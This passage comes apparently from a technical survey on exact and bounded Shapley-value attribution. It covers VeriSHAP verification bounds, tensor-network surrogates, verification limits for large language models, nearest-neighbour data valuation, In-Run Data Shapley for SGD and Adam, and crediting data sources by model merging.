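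Tighter bounds also did little to speed up the exact results. In a separate test on one input per dataset, computing exact values for the car data took 257 seconds with plain intervals and 315 seconds with the tighter linear bounds. VeriSHAP probably had to split most branches down to single coalitions, as expected from the version that needs constant values.

The approximate results are more impressive, since the sonar data has 60 features and nobody can enumerate their 2⁶⁰ coalitions. After 400 seconds, linear bounds limited the error to 1.1% of the output, while interval bounds limited it only to 29%. But if the 60 features shared the output equally, each would get only 1.7% of it, so even an error of 1.1% is coarse. An error of 10% can identify a dominant feature but can't rank typical ones. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, VeriSHAP found no tight bounds, although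 two of the networks had only 8 and 16 hidden neurons.

Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on an image classifier for handwritten digits, dividing the image into 64 squares and setting absent squares to zero. VeriSHAP found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds, even though 64 players have more than 10¹⁹ coalitions. It didn't have to evaluate every coalition because its bounds proved that the value was constant across many of them, probably because the digits are on a black background, where removing a square often changes nothing. The run took 512 rounds of at most 4,096 branches, or about two million splits, which is roughly the work of enumerating every coalition of 21 players. The same network could have taken far longer if fewer squares had been irrelevant.

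Computation time depends less on the size of the network than on how complicated its behaviour is. On the mushroom data, Boetius and colleagues increased the hidden layer from 1 to 32,768 neurons, and the time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. But nearly all of these networks solved the same easy task perfectly, so they probably computed similar functions. Changing the type of neuron had a large effect. With eight hidden neurons, computing exact values took 25 seconds for ReLUs and 670 seconds for tanh neurons, whose response is curved everywhere.

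Users can at least tell early whether a run is likely to succeed. The width of the first bounds predicts how many branches are needed to get within 10%, with a correlation of 0.96 on logarithmic scales.

### Checking the sampling methods

Exact values also make it possible to measure the errors of sampling methods on neural networks with more than 20 features. Leverage SHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as in earlier results on smaller problems. The tree hybrid, which had the lowest error in the earlier benchmark, did well on some datasets and badly on others. This supports the suspicion that it had benefited from explaining random forests in that benchmark. The linear hybrid was about as accurate as Leverage SHAP.

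Boetius and colleagues also ran KernelSHAP and the tree hybrid on the mushroom, credit and car data with as many samples as fitted into GPU memory. Neither reached VeriSHAP's accuracy. A single sampling run was much faster but gave no estimate of its error, so they repeated each run 100 times to see how much the estimates varied. With these repeats, KernelSHAP took 346, 123 and 351 seconds on the three datasets, while VeriSHAP computed exact values in 25, 133 and 316 seconds.

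A user who only wants a rough idea of the variation could repeat the run ten times, in a tenth of the time. KernelSHAP would then be much faster than VeriSHAP on the credit and car data, but still slower on the mushroom data, taking about 35 seconds compared with 25. Boetius and colleagues present VeriSHAP as a complement to estimators when high accuracy and precision are required, rather than a replacement. Their evidence supports this for small networks with up to about 25 features.

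### Can a network be replaced by something easier?

Another approach is to approximate the network by a model whose Shapley values are easy to compute exactly. One candidate is a *tensor network*, which stores a large table of numbers as many small tables that are multiplied together. Any game with n players can be written as a table of 2ⁿ numbers, one for each coalition. In a *tensor train*, the simplest useful kind of tensor network, each player has two small matrices, one for being present and one for being absent. A coalition's value is the product of n matrices, one from each player, chosen by whether that player is in the coalition.

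A product game is a tensor train whose matrices are single numbers, and the integral that Mohammadi and colleagues use also works for larger matrices if one averages each player's two matrices instead of its two factors. Some games that look difficult then take very little computation, including the odd-or-even game, on which VeriSHAP's branching fails. In that game, a present player swaps the states "odd" and "even" and an absent player leaves them unchanged, so 2 × 2 matrices describe it completely.

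The matrices' required size depends on how much information the chain must carry about earlier players. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) proved that the Shapley values of a tensor train's input features can be computed in polynomial time if a tensor train also describes the data distribution. With enough parallel processors, the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. For tensor networks of arbitrary shape, the problem is #P-hard.

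They also showed that *binarized* neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, can be converted into tensor trains. Each neuron in these networks fires when at least R of its inputs, some of them negated, are on. The conversion takes time proportional to Rᵂ times a polynomial, where W is the number of neurons in the widest layer. Narrow networks are therefore manageable even if they are very deep, but a single wide hidden layer makes the problem hard. With R = 10, a width of 8 gives a factor of 10⁸ and a width of 64 gives 10⁶⁴. The layers of large language models are thousands of units wide, and their weights are not limited to two values.

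Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, fit a tensor network to the model's outputs instead of converting the model, then compute the fitted network's Shapley values exactly. Their method is deterministic once the fit is done, but it doesn't guarantee how close these values are to the original model's. The earlier error bound for surrogates applies, but it requires the worst error over all coalitions, and they check the fit only on samples. Bounding that worst error is again a verification problem.

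The tests on real data used three-layer networks with 8 to 10 input features. Each fit took about 250 model calls and covered 100 neighbouring inputs. On a diabetes dataset, the estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.994 to the exact Shapley values, where 1 means the same direction. Explaining one input took 68 milliseconds, including its share of the fitting time. A sampling method with 100 calls scored 0.990 in 88 milliseconds.

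The sampling method's mean squared error nearly doubled when it used ten times as many calls. This is odd, because 1,000 calls are nearly enough to evaluate all 1,024 coalitions of ten features. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that tensor networks are more accurate than sampling. Evaluating every coalition would also have been easy at this size.

Heidari and colleagues tested larger problems only on synthetic functions with 50 or 100 inputs, of which a tenth mattered. With ten model calls per input, they correctly identified between 64% and 98% of the important inputs, depending on the function. Their standard fitting scheme also uses 2n² specially chosen calls for n players, which would be 131,072 calls for 256 players. They found that the fit can fail when the model's behaviour changes abruptly, and suggested using larger matrices or a smaller neighbourhood of inputs then.

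### How far away are large language models?

The annual verification competition gives a good idea of what current tools attempt. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the networks that teams had to analyse in July 2026:

| Network | Parameters | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 input values |
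| Image generators, some with transformer layers | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 inputs |
| Residual networks for small images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 to 9,408 inputs |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 inputs |

Even at these sizes, the tools did not settle every question about the networks entered. The vision transformers are the closest to language models in design, but their creators had to simplify them considerably, using two or three layers with three attention heads each and replacing the usual normalisation with an easier operation. Large language models have billions of parameters, so they are at least 10,000 times as large.

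The competition's questions are also easier than bounding a Shapley value. For the vision transformers, each colour value may change by at most 1/255 of its range, and the tool only has to prove that the label stays the same. VeriSHAP has to cover a far larger region, containing every mixture of present and absent features. Tools can fail even on small regions. When one of the competition's organisers tested six seven-layer image classifiers, the leading tool failed to settle 5% of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each. For one of the wider networks, it failed on 14%.

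Attention makes the bounds looser because it multiplies uncertain quantities. It multiplies queries by keys, turns the results into proportions, and multiplies those by values that are also uncertain. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic also gives a range of −1 to 1 for x times x, although a square is never negative. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that simple bounds fail even on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. When the input could change slightly in any direction, the bounds for two attention heads reached their limits, so the heads looked identical. A more structured description of the possible inputs, based on paraphrases, distinguished them.

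The bounds also get looser with each layer. If each layer made the ranges 1.5 times as wide as necessary, after 32 layers they would be about 430,000 times as wide as necessary. Once the bounds on a branch are wider than the range of values the network can produce, they are useless, and VeriSHAP has to keep splitting until few players are free, which saves little computation over enumeration. The same would happen if the switches controlled attention heads instead of input features, because the bounds would still have to pass through all the later layers.

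Computing time per branch is a lesser problem. Interval bounds take roughly as long as two forward passes, so if a forward pass took a tenth of a second, two million branches would take about five days on one machine. Tighter bounds need more time and memory. In one test by Boetius and colleagues, CROWN, a standard linear method, ran out of GPU memory on every network, so they used a less demanding variant that combines it with intervals. A more accurate method, α-CROWN, gave looser Shapley bounds on the two largest datasets in that test because it processed fewer branches in the available time.

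More hardware would help with the memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) takes two techniques that developers use to spread large models over many GPUs and applies them to verification. But more GPUs don't make a given bound tighter, and they can't keep up with the number of branches, which doubles with each additional player.

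Some researchers instead change the model until it is simple enough to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in a language model the size of GPT-2 with a short symbolic program and retrains the rest under constraints. The resulting circuit handles quotation marks and has three connections. The paper proves several properties of this circuit for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, but states explicitly that this does not verify the original GPT-2. Shapley values computed for such a modified model would carry over to the original only with a bound on the difference between the two.

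## What can be guaranteed for individual training examples?

Guarantees for individual training examples are easiest to get for nearest-neighbour classifiers, because training them only means storing the examples. To classify an input, the classifier finds the K stored examples most similar to it and takes a vote among their labels. If some of those examples are absent, the next nearest ones replace them.

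### Exact values from a single sort

Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, used this to compute the exact Shapley values of all N examples at once. A coalition's value is the number of correct votes among its K nearest members, divided by K. Number the examples from nearest to farthest, and let mᵢ be 1 if example i has the correct label and 0 if not. When N is at least K,

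φ_N = m_N / N, and

φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + [(mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁) / K] × [min(K, i) / i].

The program starts with the farthest example and works inwards. Sorting the N examples by distance takes up most of the computation, on the order of N log N steps per test question. By linearity, an example's value for a whole test set is the average of its values for the individual questions.

The second formula comes from swapping two adjacent examples, i and i + 1. The swap affects the vote only if fewer than K nearer examples are present, and it then changes the value by (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)/K. There are i − 1 nearer examples. If examples join in random order, the swapped example is equally likely to take any of the i positions relative to them, so fewer than K of them precede it with probability min(K, i)/i.

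Suppose there are four examples, only the nearest one votes (K = 1), and all but the second have the correct label:

| | Example 1 (nearest) | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label? | yes | no | yes | yes | |
| Exact value | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Truncated, ε = 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Truncated, ε = 1/3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Example 2 does harm when it joins after example 3 or 4 but before example 1, which happens in a quarter of all orders. Examples 3 and 4 help only when they join first.

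The last two rows show a deterministic approximation by Jia and colleagues. From the Kth example onwards, the ith example in the queue has a value of at most 1/i in absolute size. They therefore set K* to K or 1/ε (rounded up), whichever is larger, give zero to example K* and everything beyond it, and run the recursion inwards from there. Every value is then certain to be within ε of the exact one. The nearer examples' values are all off by the same amount, so their ranking is correct, but the total can be wrong, as the last row shows.

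With a million examples, K = 5 and ε = 0.01, the approximation needs only the 100 nearest examples. But the values for one question add up to at most 1, so their average is at most a millionth. Guaranteeing an error below that average would require all million neighbours. This matters when most of an example's value comes from many small credits across different questions.

Truncation saves time only if the program can find the nearest examples without sorting the rest. Jia and colleagues use *locality-sensitive hashing*, which assigns similar examples to the same bucket with high probability. Hashing can miss a neighbour, so the guarantee again has a failure probability δ. On 10 million images, hashing was 4.6 times as fast as the exact method. The exact method was faster for strict tolerances, and it was up to a thousand times as fast as Monte Carlo sampling.

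*A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) changes the value function. The original divides by K even when a coalition has fewer than K members, which understates the accuracy of small coalitions. The new version divides by the number of votes cast and gives the empty coalition the accuracy of a random guess. With two classes, this lowers every exact value in the table by 0.125. The new version is just as fast and was better at finding mislabelled examples on most datasets. Both versions are exact, so the guarantee is no basis for choosing between them.

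### Weighted votes

Many nearest-neighbour classifiers give closer examples more weight. The simple recursion fails for these classifiers because the effect of swapping one example for another depends on which other examples vote. Jia and colleagues' exact algorithm for this case checks every group of up to K examples. With 10,000 examples and K = 5, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ groups.

*Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Wang, Mittal and Jia, 2024) reduces the time to the order of N² by changing the game so that weights are rounded to a fixed number of levels and each answer is scored as right or wrong. With two classes, votes for the correct label count as positive and votes for the wrong one as negative, and the classifier is right if the sum isn't negative. Adding an example can then only change the score by 1, −1 or 0, so computing its Shapley value means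 counting the coalitions in which it flips the answer. Rounded weights have a limited number of possible sums, and a program can count the coalitions for each sum without listing them. Weighted majority games with small weights are tractable for the same reason.

Rounding can create ties between examples but never reverses their order, and in the experiments it changed the values only slightly. The paper also gives a faster deterministic approximation, which still treats interchangeable examples equally. On many datasets, it identified low-quality data as well as the exact version did.

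### Neighbours in a large model's embedding space

Practitioners often use nearest neighbours as a substitute for a larger model. They use a neural network to compute a vector (the *embedding*) for every training example, then apply the recursion to the distances between these vectors. This gives exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour vote in the embedding space.

These values don't measure what the examples contributed to training the network. The network stays the same for every coalition, so if it learned from the same examples, a coalition without example i still uses features that i helped to shape. A document that improved the network but lies far from every test question in the embedding gets almost no credit. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is unclear how closely such substitutes match the original learning algorithm,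 or how to interpret their scores. The problem disappears only if the deployed system itself answers by a vote among neighbours in a fixed embedding.

### Can other models ignore most of their data?

In *Local Shapley*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to use the same kind of locality in other models. For each test question, they define a *support set* of training examples that can influence the answer. In a decision tree, these are the examples that reach the same parent node as the question. In a graph neural network, which passes information between linked items, they are the items within a few links of the one being tested. Examples outside the support set get zero credit, and the Shapley sum runs only over subsets of the support set. Ten supporting examples therefore require 1,024 trainings, however large the full dataset is.

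This restriction introduces no error if every coalition's value depends only on which supporting examples it contains. The game in *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) meets this condition because every example within a fixed distance of the question votes. Ordinary nearest-neighbour classifiers don't meet it, because farther examples vote when nearer ones are absent. In the four-example case, restricting the support set to the two nearest examples changes their values from 0.75 and −0.25 to 1 and 0.

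When the restriction introduces error, Yang and colleagues bound it. Let ℓ(u) be the most by which an outside example u can change player i's marginal contribution. Since u joins before i in half of all orders, the error in i's value is at most half the sum of ℓ(u) over all outside examples. This bound provides a guarantee if someone can compute an upper limit on every ℓ(u).

The bound can be very loose, as a small case worked out here shows. Suppose K = 1, the nearest example is correct, the second nearest is wrong, and 1,000 farther ones are correct. The support set again consists of the two nearest. The nearest example adds 1 to the empty coalition but nothing to a coalition containing only one of the farther examples, so ℓ(u) is 1 for each farther example u. The bound is therefore 500, although no value in this game can exceed 1 and the true error is 0.499.

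Yang and colleagues argue that for regularised convex models, such as penalised logistic regression, ℓ(u) should be small because a single example hardly changes a model trained on many others. But ℓ(u) also has to cover small coalitions, in which one example can change the model a lot.

### The cost of training every relevant subset

Support sets of different questions often overlap. If one question depends on examples a, b and c, and another on b, c and d, each set has eight subsets, but only 12 of the 16 are distinct. Yang and colleagues prove that any algorithm that computes all these coalition values must train a model on each distinct subset at least once. Their exact algorithm, LSMR, achieves this minimum by training one model per distinct subset. The lower bound doesn't apply to algorithms that can skip the coalition values, such as the nearest-neighbour recursion.

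With 20 examples in the support set, a single question already takes about a million trainings. For large support sets, Yang and colleagues therefore return to Monte Carlo sampling. Their method LSMR-A draws random subsets of the support sets and reuses each trained model for every question whose support set contains that subset. They compared it with ordinary sampling from the full dataset:

| Model and dataset | Trainings, ordinary sampling | Trainings, LSMR-A | Time, ordinary sampling | Time, LSMR-A |
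|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted nearest neighbours, handwritten digits | 1,126 million | 0.9 million | 59 hours | 88 seconds |
| Decision tree, iris flowers | 2.8 million | 0.2 million | 24 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Support vector machine, breast cancer | 81.7 million | 0.4 million | 28 hours | 4 minutes |
| Graph neural network, linked research papers | 28.2 million | 1.7 million | 56 hours | 2 hours |

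Each method stopped once 100 further samples changed the estimates by less than 5% on average. This stopping rule is practical, but it doesn't bound the error.

The savings are impressive, but the models are tiny. If each training run took an hour, the 1.7 million runs for the graph network would take 194 years on one machine. Reusing trained models was also essential for the support vector machine, whose support sets contained about 30% of the data. Without reuse, sampling within those sets took 32 million training runs, several times as many as truncated Monte Carlo on the full dataset.

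The local values correlated with those from ordinary sampling at 0.516 to 0.839, with the best agreement for nearest neighbours. At 0.516, one set of values explains only about a quarter of the variance in the other. For nearest neighbours, doubling the support set from 10 to 20 examples raised the correlation from 0.839 to 0.901. Yet the local values were better for choosing data. Training on the top 10% of examples gave 70.4% accuracy with local values from 10 neighbours and 60.0% with the global estimates.

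The published sampling guarantee for LSMR-A appears to be too strong. If no coalition's value exceeds B in absolute size, the theorem requires B² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples, as if one sample could move an estimate by at most B. But the algorithm multiplies some coalition values by up to the size of the support set plus one. With ten supporting examples and a game in which every coalition is worth 1, the variance per sample is about 6.4, but the theorem can hold only if it is at most 0.25, so an analyst would need at least 26 times as many samples as the theorem requires. The weights in the published algorithm are also correct only when questions that share a model have support sets of equal size, which is not generally true for trees or graphs.

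For deep networks, Yang and colleagues suggest using the nearest training examples in the embedding space as the support set, but they acknowledge that the gap between local and global values may be wider for these networks. Every training example changes the shared weights, so examples outside the set can still matter.

### Dividing the credit for one training run

Wang and colleagues' *In-Run Data Shapley* avoids retraining by dividing the credit for a single training run instead of comparing models trained on different datasets.

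Stochastic gradient descent trains a network in many small steps. Each step takes a batch of examples and computes each one's *gradient*, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss on that example fastest. It then moves the weights a short distance against these gradients, scaled by the learning rate η. In-Run Data Shapley treats every step as a separate game whose players are the examples in the batch. A coalition's value is how much the loss on a chosen validation text would fall if only the coalition's gradients moved the weights at that step. Because the Shapley value is linear, an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values over the steps.

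A batch of 16 examples already has 65,536 coalitions. Since each step is small, Wang and colleagues replace the change in loss with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its derivatives there. With g_z for the gradient of training example z and g_val for that of the validation text, the first-order formula is

φ_z ≈ η g_val · g_z.

An example gets credit if it pushes the weights in a direction that also lowers the validation loss. In this approximation it adds the same amount to every coalition, so its Shapley value is simply that amount. The second-order formula is

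φ_z ≈ η g_val · g_z − (η²/2) g_zᵀ H (Σ gⱼ), summed over all examples j in the batch,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. (Both formulas count a fall in loss as positive, while the original ones have the opposite sign.) The new term describes how pairs of examples interact. The Shapley value splits each pair's interaction equally, so the sum over coalitions again reduces to a short formula.

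For example, suppose a model has one weight w, currently 1, and the validation loss is w²/2. The batch contains two identical examples, each with a gradient of 1, and η is 0.1. The step takes w to 0.8 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.32, a drop of 0.18. The first-order formula gives each example 0.1, which overestimates the total drop as 0.2. The second-order formula accounts for the second copy reducing the loss less than the first, and gives each example 0.09. This is exact here because the loss is quadratic.

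Computing a separate gradient for every example would slow training considerably. In a linear layer, however, an example's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input a and the error signal b from backpropagation. The dot product of two gradients is therefore (a₁ · a₂)(b₁ · b₂), and ordinary training already computes all four vectors. The program adds the validation text to the batch and gets every first-order score from one backward pass. Second-order scores take a second pass.

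### The language-model experiment

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the Pile, a large public text collection, with copyrighted material removed. Calculating first-order values added little to the training time, while calculating second-order values roughly doubled it. Both calculations were more than 30 times as fast as a direct implementation.

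About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values. A model retrained without them needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Another test used GPT-4 to paraphrase training texts and checked where the originals ranked among some 320,000 texts. The originals ranked first for light paraphrases and about 32nd for heavy ones. For new text that shared only the topic, they ranked about 142nd on average, while a method based on word overlap ranked them about 20,900th.

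These results show that the scores contain useful information, but not that they match Shapley values based on retraining. In-Run Data Shapley starts every step from the weights that the full dataset produced. Leaving an example out of a step changes the result of that step but not the starting point of later ones. If an early text makes later texts easier to learn, it gets no credit for that. So for a coalition of half the data, the sum over steps is not the score of a model trained on that half. Yang and colleagues found that on the graph network, In-Run values were further from the retraining-based values than LSMR-A's were, and were less useful for choosing data.

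In return, the scores describe the one model that was actually trained, including its particular batches and starting weights, and they contain no retraining noise. A company that wants to credit the data behind a deployed model may well prefer this game.

### Is there a bound on the Taylor error?

Wang and colleagues state that the error per step is of order η² for the first-order formula and η³ for the second-order one. They give no constants, so these rates don't provide a numerical bound on the error. They also measured the error on GPT-2 by drawing 20 random coalitions for each batch and comparing the approximate change in loss with the actual one. After they removed 20% of the results as outliers, the average error was generally below 10% for the first-order approximation and below 4% for the second-order one. This test doesn't rule out a large error on an untested coalition.

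The error can be bounded in principle. If the curvature of the validation loss is at most L everywhere along a step, the first-order value of a coalition is off by at most L/2 times the squared length of its update. As with any surrogate, the error in a Shapley value is then at most twice the largest error in a coalition's value. In the one-weight example, L is 1 and the longest update is 0.2, so a coalition's value is off by at most 1/2 × 0.2² = 0.02. The bound on the Shapley error is therefore 0.04, and the true error is 0.01. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would roughly halve the total bound for a run.

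A guarantee for a language model would require proving a bound on the curvature at every set of weights between the starting point and all possible partial updates. Existing verification tools give very loose bounds for transformers. Computing some steps exactly is a more practical check. With 16 examples per batch and a tenth of a second per forward pass, evaluating all 65,536 coalitions of one step takes less than two hours. This would give the true Taylor error of every player at that step but not at the others, and the GPT-2 run had up to 500,000 steps.

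### The wrong optimiser

A bound on the Taylor expansion would not cover the error from a mismatch in optimisers. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW, but their formulas assume plain gradient descent. Like other optimisers in the Adam family, which most large models use, AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each weight by the typical size of its gradients.

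*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives Data Shapley formulas for training with Adam. Even to first order, the examples' effects are no longer additive, because one example's presence changes the scaling for the others. The paper restores additivity by redefining the game with the optimiser's stored state held fixed. It then approximates the scaling by a linear function, so a single backward pass is enough. Training GPT-2 small with this method ran at 95% of normal speed.

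Within a single run, the Adam formula's scores had a correlation of 0.999 with the actual effect of one Adam step, compared with 0.84 for the older formula. The abstract gives 0.11 for the older formula, but this appears to come from comparing two separate runs, one with each optimiser, so it reflects differences between the runs as well as between the formulas. The fast version's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the full Adam formula, but none of these measured correlations puts a bound on the error.

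One result is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment. When a validation text partly repeated a training text, the older formula ranked that training text about 166th out of roughly 1,000, while the Adam formula ranked it about third. Yet when Wang and colleagues used the older formula on a model trained with AdamW, it ranked such texts first out of 320,000. The two experiments used different models and datasets, but that hardly explains so large a gap.

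In a more practical test, Ding and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 10% of 5,000 film-review sentences and retrained a classifier. Averaged over three runs, its accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 87.0% after removing a random 10%. The difference is about 15 of the 872 validation sentences.

The Adam method has not been tested on larger models than the original method. The speed test used the same 124-million-parameter model, and the text-matching test used an 82-million-parameter one. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) applies the first-order formula to whole languages in multilingual training, which greatly reduces the number of players. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for attributing model behaviour to training data, estimates leave-one-out effects instead of Shapley values, on the assumption that the effects of removing several examples roughly add up. Leave-one-out scores would equal Shapley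 values if these effects added up exactly, but duplicate documents are enough to break this assumption.

### Do training examples ever form a product game?

QuadraSHAP can guarantee an error for thousands of players if each one multiplies a coalition's value by a fixed factor. Training examples do this in one simple setting, worked out here. Suppose there are two fixed hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, each of which gives a probability for every possible example, and the examples are independent under either hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, the odds of H₁ against H₂ after seeing a coalition S are

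odds(S) = prior odds × ∏ rⱼ, multiplied over the examples j in S,

where rⱼ is the probability of example j under H₁ divided by its probability under H₂. With even prior odds and three examples whose ratios are 2, 3 and 0.5, this is the product game from the earlier worked example, with the same Shapley values. With 10,000 examples, QuadraSHAP's error bound would apply unchanged. If the analyst takes the logarithm of the odds as the value, even this is unnecessary, because each example's Shapley value is then just the logarithm of its ratio.

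The value loses the structure when it is a prediction based on many hypotheses. Each hypothesis's weight is still a product over the examples, but the prediction divides one sum of such products by another, and the quotient is generally not a short sum of products.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for whole data sources in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*. They study language models that learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. If a model is trained on one source after another and reaches the exact optimum each time, every source multiplies the odds between two fixed responses by its own factor. The proof assumes that each source's data determine how the model should score all responses relative to each other. A single comparison contains no information about a third response, so the result doesn't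 carry over to individual examples.

A training example does not multiply a retrained network's loss by a fixed factor. Suppose a model's loss on a question is 4 without a certain document, 2 after training on one copy and 1.9 after training on two. The first copy multiplies the loss by 0.5 and the second by 0.95, whichever copy comes first. In a product game, both would multiply it by 0.5, and the loss would fall to 1. Similar documents overlap in the same way, to a lesser degree. Gradient descent also makes each example's effect depend on the current weights, and therefore on the examples that came before.

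An analyst who suspects a product structure can test it on two examples with four training runs, which add neither example, only the first, only the second, or both to the same base dataset. If the structure holds, the score with both examples times the score with neither equals the product of the two scores with one example each. A mismatch clearly larger than the noise between training runs rules the structure out, but a match doesn't prove that it holds for other coalitions.

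## What can be guaranteed for whole data sources?

The value of a source can differ from the sum of its examples' values. *DU-Shapley* (Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two examples, x₁ and x₂, that are worth 1 together and nothing separately. One source holds x₁, a second holds x₂, and a third holds two copies of x₂. If the three sources are the players, their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If the four examples are the players and each source receives the sum of its examples' values, the sources get 3/4, 1/12 and 1/6. The third source then gets twice as much as the second for the same information. To credit sources, we therefore have to treat them as the players, and there are often few enough of them to compute the Shapley values exactly.

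### When is it possible to try every coalition?

Eight sources form 256 coalitions. An analyst who trains and tests a model on each one can then compute the Shapley sum in well under a second with no approximation error, so neither sampling nor quadrature can improve on it. The scores still vary with the random seed of each training run. Training takes up nearly all the computing time, and each additional source doubles it. The table shows how many sources an analyst can handle this way in 30 days.

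| One training run takes | Sources, with one machine | Sources, with 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 15 | 22 |
| 1 hour | 9 | 16 |
| 1 day | 4 | 11 |
| 1 week | 2 | 8 |

With more sources than this, the analyst has to sample coalitions or use less compute for each evaluation. With 21 sources, Hoeffding's bound requires about 2.8 million sampled evaluations to get every value within one percentage point with 95% probability, but full enumeration takes only 2.1 million. Sampling with that guarantee takes fewer evaluations than full enumeration only with 22 or more sources. If the analyst accepts the normal approximation and 96 random orders are enough, sampling takes fewer evaluations with 10 or more sources.

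*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses 64 random orders and stores each coalition's score to avoid training on it twice. With eight sources, 64 orders contain about 187 of the 256 coalitions on average, so training on the remaining 69 would give the exact Shapley values. With 20 sources, 64 orders contain about 1,100 of more than a million coalitions, so sampling is clearly worthwhile.

The same paper reduces the compute needed for each evaluation by training proxy models. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) credits contributors to image generators by estimating each coalition's score with a training-free proxy. Shortcuts like these are surrogates, so the earlier error bound helps only if someone can bound the surrogate's error for every coalition. Checking that directly would require the training runs that the shortcut avoids.

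### Can merged models replace retraining?

One shortcut does come with a theoretical error bound. In *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (Alipour and Amiri, 2026), each source fine-tunes its own copy of a shared pretrained model, and the resulting change in the weights is the source's *task vector*. The method evaluates a coalition by adding its members' task vectors, scaled by a factor α, to the pretrained weights and testing the merged model. With eight sources, this requires eight training runs instead of 255, but still 256 tests.

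Even a large speedup in evaluating each coalition allows only a few more sources. If training takes 20 minutes and testing takes one, merging makes each evaluation 21 times as fast, which allows four more sources in the same time.

A merged model generally differs from one trained on the combined data. In *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) compared the two under full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the data. After one step, merging and joint training give exactly the same weights (with suitably matched learning rates), because all the gradients are computed at the same starting point. From the second step on, the gradients for each source are computed at the weights of the model trained on that source, and the merged weights differ from the jointly trained ones by an amount proportional to η², plus smaller terms, where η is the learning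 rate.

Alipour and Amiri turn this into a bound on the Shapley values of n sources:

|error in φᵢ| ≤ (2αn² − 2αn + 2n + α − 1) × L × C, where C = [(h + 1)(h + 2)/2] × H × G.

L is the most the loss can change per unit of distance the weights move. C combines the number of training steps h, the largest gradient norm G and the largest curvature H of the loss. The first factor adds the worst-case gaps for a coalition of n sources and one of n − 1. With α fixed at 0.3, this factor is 49 for eight sources and 175 for sixteen, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of sources. Alipour and Amiri average the task vectors within each coalition in their experiments, and the same derivation then gives 4n − 2 for the first factor, or 30 for eight sources.

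Suppose a model trains on these eight sources for three steps, with L = 1, G = 1 and H = 10. Then C is 100 and the bound is 3,000. A classifier that guesses among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

The printed formula leaves out the factor η² from Zhou and colleagues' theorem. With η = 0.1, a realistic step size at this curvature, restoring that factor lowers the bound to 30, which is still useless. With η = 0.00001, the learning rate in the vision experiments, the bound falls to 0.0000003, but three steps of this size can't change the loss by more than 0.00003, so the model would have learned almost nothing. The theorem doesn't cover the actual experiments, which used the Adam optimiser on small batches, with many steps per pass through the data.

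An analyst would also have to prove upper limits on G and H. Zhou and colleagues give formulas for simple feed-forward networks that multiply the weight norms of all the layers. For 12 layers with a norm of 2 each and inputs of norm 1, the limit on G alone is about 5,800. The theorem also assumes that terms of order η³ are negligible. The result helps explain why merging works after short training, but it can't be used as a guarantee for a real model.

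For larger numbers of sources, Alipour and Amiri sample m marginal contributions per source. This adds a sampling error, which they bound with Hoeffding's inequality. When value is measured by accuracy and m = 77, the largest budget in their timing comparison, the bound on this error is 0.31 at 95% confidence.

The privacy protocol adds a further error. The buyer must never see a single source's model, so the calculation omits every contribution to a coalition with fewer than two members. With eight sources, those contributions carry a quarter of the weight in each Shapley value. If a single contribution can be as large as 1, the omission can cause an error of 0.25, which is twice what each source would get if a total of 1 were split equally.

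In practice, merging was far more accurate than the bound suggests. Alipour and Amiri treated nine language datasets as sources and trained a small model on every coalition to get reference values. With three target tasks, the root-mean-square error was about 0.04, and merging put an average of four or five of the 36 pairs of sources in the wrong order. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the nine sources have an average value of at most 0.11. With an error of about 0.04, merging can therefore identify the strongest sources but can't reliably separate similar ones.

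### Rebuilding coalitions from one model per source

A more exact reconstruction is possible for language models that train on one source of human preferences after another. Tamine and colleagues proved that, with exact optimisation, each source multiplies the odds between two responses by its own factor. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the base model, training on source A alone makes the first twice as likely as the second, and training on source B alone makes it three times as likely. Training on both, in either order, then makes it six times as likely.

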